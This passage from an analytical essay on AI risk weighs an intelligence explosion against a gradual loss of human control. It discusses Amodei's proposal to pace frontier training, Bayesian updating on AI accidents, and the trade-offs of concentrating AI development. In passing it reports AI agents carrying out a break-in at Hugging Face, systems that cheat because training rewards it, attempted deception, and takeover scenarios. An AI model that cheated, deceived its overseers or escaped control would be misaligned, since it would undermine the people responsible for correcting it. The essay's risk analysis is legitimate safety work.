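The best evidence comes from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

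A 14-day wait would add only about 16% to a generation that took 90 days, but it would triple the length of one that took seven. The rule would therefore hardly slow today's research, though it would limit an explosion to about 26 generations a year. The 90-day wait at the top of the range Amodei wants in law would limit it to four.

It is less clear that the accident caused this restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had triggered the training delay. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international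 agreement.

According to the newsletter The Option Space, past warnings led to such agreements when the cause was clear, the damage crossed borders, governments' interests aligned, and a solution was ready. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, and the tools for pacing AI research internationally don't yet exist. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that there may well never be a warning that produces an adequate response.

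Public reactions also depend on what people blame. Jedlička notes that if companies lay off staff, the real reason may matter less politically than what the public thinks it was. An outage that AI didn't cause could therefore lead to new restrictions if people blamed AI for it, and a real AI failure might lead to none if it looked like a software bug.

The argument also applies only to failures that people can see. Accidents may make people more careful, but a slow handover of control that makes most of them richer probably won't.

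### Does the danger need an explosion?

The third possibility is that gradual failures bear on a separate question:

1. If people can lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion, the case for concern doesn't depend on one.
2. People can lose control without an explosion.
3. So someone who refutes the explosion has not refuted the case for concern.

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, describes how the case for concern came to rely less on sudden jumps. Several steps in Bostrom's version depended on such a jump. Without one, a single system would be unlikely to gain a decisive lead over all the others, people could learn from trial and error, and weaker systems would probably be caught trying to deceive them. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a jump but kept the worry that AI would pursue the wrong goals. Their version depends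 on how far AI in general surpasses people, rather than on how far the best AI surpasses the second best.

Even without a sudden jump, people might not correct bad goals while the systems are still weak. A reviewer of Adamczewski's essay argued that noticing the problem doesn't make it easy to fix, and that a system might behave well enough to be worth using anyway. This is realistic, because companies already sell systems that sometimes cheat.

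Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a sudden takeoff and that people would lose control in half of those cases. That contributes ten percentage points of risk. If people would also lose control gradually in 10% of the cases without a takeoff, that adds another eight points, for a total of 18%. The takeoff now accounts for a little over half the risk instead of all of it, but its probability is still 20%. If a takeoff were impossible, a 10% risk would remain.

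This argument is the most secure of the five because it doesn't depend on any particular forecast about self-improvement. It should lead people to worry about other risks as well as an intelligence explosion, but it isn't a reason to think an explosion is less likely.

### Two feedback loops

Both dangers involve a process that feeds on itself, which makes it tempting to treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

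| | Self-improvement | Handing work over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **What grows** | AI's ability to do AI research | The share of work and decisions that AI handles |
| **What feeds back** | Better AI builds its successor faster | People lose the skills and bargaining power to refuse the next handover |
| **What stops it** | Diminishing returns, scarce chips, coordination costs, or an enforced wait | Organised resistance, enforceable agreements, or a breakdown of the systems |
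| **What warning it gives** | Faster progress in company records, perhaps only months ahead | Lost skills and a falling share of income for labour, over years or decades, though prosperity may hide them |

The share of decisions that AI makes can't exceed 100%, so the handover has to slow down eventually, while AI's research ability has no such obvious ceiling. A country could hand over every decision to software that never improved, and a laboratory could improve its software enormously before anyone outside used it.

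The loops can still strengthen each other. Better AI is more tempting to rely on, and relying on it may make the research harder to restrain. The gradual loss of control could even come after the takeoff begins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists an accidental AI takeover and an incremental surrender of control as separate challenges that might arise during the same explosion.

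### How much should an accident change our minds?

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that someone gives a sudden takeoff a 20% chance, and then a serious AI accident happens. If a takeoff were coming, the chance of such an accident might have been 90%, because companies would be rushing out powerful systems. If it weren't coming, the chance might still have been 80%, because companies make mistakes with ordinary AI too. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a takeoff:

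(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

The accident raises the probability by only about two percentage points because it was likely either way. On the same figures, a period with no accident would have lowered the probability to 11%. That result would have been more informative because it would have been more surprising.

Many of the 44 incidents that METR documented probably share causes, such as training that rewards cheating, so it would also be a mistake to count each one as new evidence. Once we know about those causes, we should expect more incidents whether or not a takeoff is coming. Treating all 44 as independent evidence of the strength assumed above would wrongly raise the probability from 20% to 98%.

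Evidence about self-improvement would be much stronger. Suppose a laboratory's progress kept accelerating while its chips and staff stayed the same. If the chance of seeing this were 60% with a takeoff coming and 20% without one, one such finding would raise the probability of a takeoff from 20% to 43%.

An accident can be evidence of both fragility and ability, so it helps to consider the two separately. Knight Capital's failure shows only fragility, since the code that lost the money was simple and had been out of use for almost ten years. The Hugging Face break-in shows both, since OpenAI missed the warning signs and the agents were skilled attackers, though attacking computers is a different skill from designing better AI.

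The same distinction applies to Amodei's warning about a more capable swarm. The incident is good evidence of misalignment, but the forecast of greater capabilities needs other evidence, such as METR's measurements.

Fragility still matters for the overall danger. Suppose the accident also raises the chance that people would lose control of a takeoff from 50% to 60%. The chance of a takeoff that escapes control then rises from 10% to about 13%, compared with 11% if only the chance of a takeoff had changed. Most of what we learned from this accident is therefore about people and institutions.

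### Two bad inferences

Complex systems have been failing since at least 1979, long before anyone could automate AI research, so their failures are not evidence that a takeoff will happen soon. An AI laboratory is also a complex system, and if unforeseen failures are common in such systems, they should sometimes interrupt self-improvement too.

The slow build-up of past disasters doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff, because an event can be sudden even when its causes build up slowly. Knight Capital's collapse was sudden even though its mistakes had built up for years. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risks to the growth of nuclear arsenals, which took decades, although a nuclear war could be over in hours. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) answers the question of how people might lose control of an AI model with Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and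 then suddenly".

Investigators can trace almost any disaster back over many years, because every event has earlier causes. A sudden takeoff would have a long history too, including the six decades of computing since Good's paper. The long histories of reactor and space shuttle accidents therefore can't establish that a takeoff must be slow. To establish that, one has to show that some necessary step, such as a long training run or a physical experiment, can't be hurried or replaced.

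### Where the precautions agree and conflict

Some precautions would help against both dangers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving, and who oversees important decisions. The figures on improvement could reveal an explosion, and the records of oversight could reveal a slow handover. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, would also serve both purposes, and banking already has something similar. Training people to work without AI would preserve skills that institutions need both in emergencies and in ordinary times.

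Other precautions conflict with each other. Kasirzadeh argues that the risk of one abrupt catastrophe calls for central control, as with nuclear weapons, while accumulating risks call for many separate bodies that watch different parts of society. She proposes combining the two approaches, with central oversight of advanced AI development and distributed monitoring of everything else. This is sensible for monitoring, but it doesn't settle how many companies should build the most advanced systems.

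Concentrating development in fewer hands could slow a race, because fewer rivals would have to agree to wait. It would also create a single point of failure. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 2% chance a year of a disastrous failure. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%, compared with 2% with one. If a single escaped system could ruin everyone, one laboratory is safer. But if the danger is that society loses all the AI it depends on, five are far safer, because the chance that all of them fail in the same year is about three in a billion. Shared suppliers or copied methods would make that chance much higher, but having alternatives would still give some protection.

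A powerful regulator raises the same problem. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's report that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, because nobody ensures that the officials holding the off switch will use it well. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could also use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. Splitting the power among several agencies would make such abuse harder but could delay an urgent order to stop.

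Governments face a further conflict over their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues recommend bringing AI into policymaking so that institutions can respond faster during an intelligence explosion. But this would also make the state less dependent on people, which Kulveit and colleagues fear. A ministry could reduce this conflict by using AI to draft its emergency plans while keeping enough trained officials to check them and do the work unaided. Checking takes time, though, so the ministry would lose some of the speed it gained from AI.
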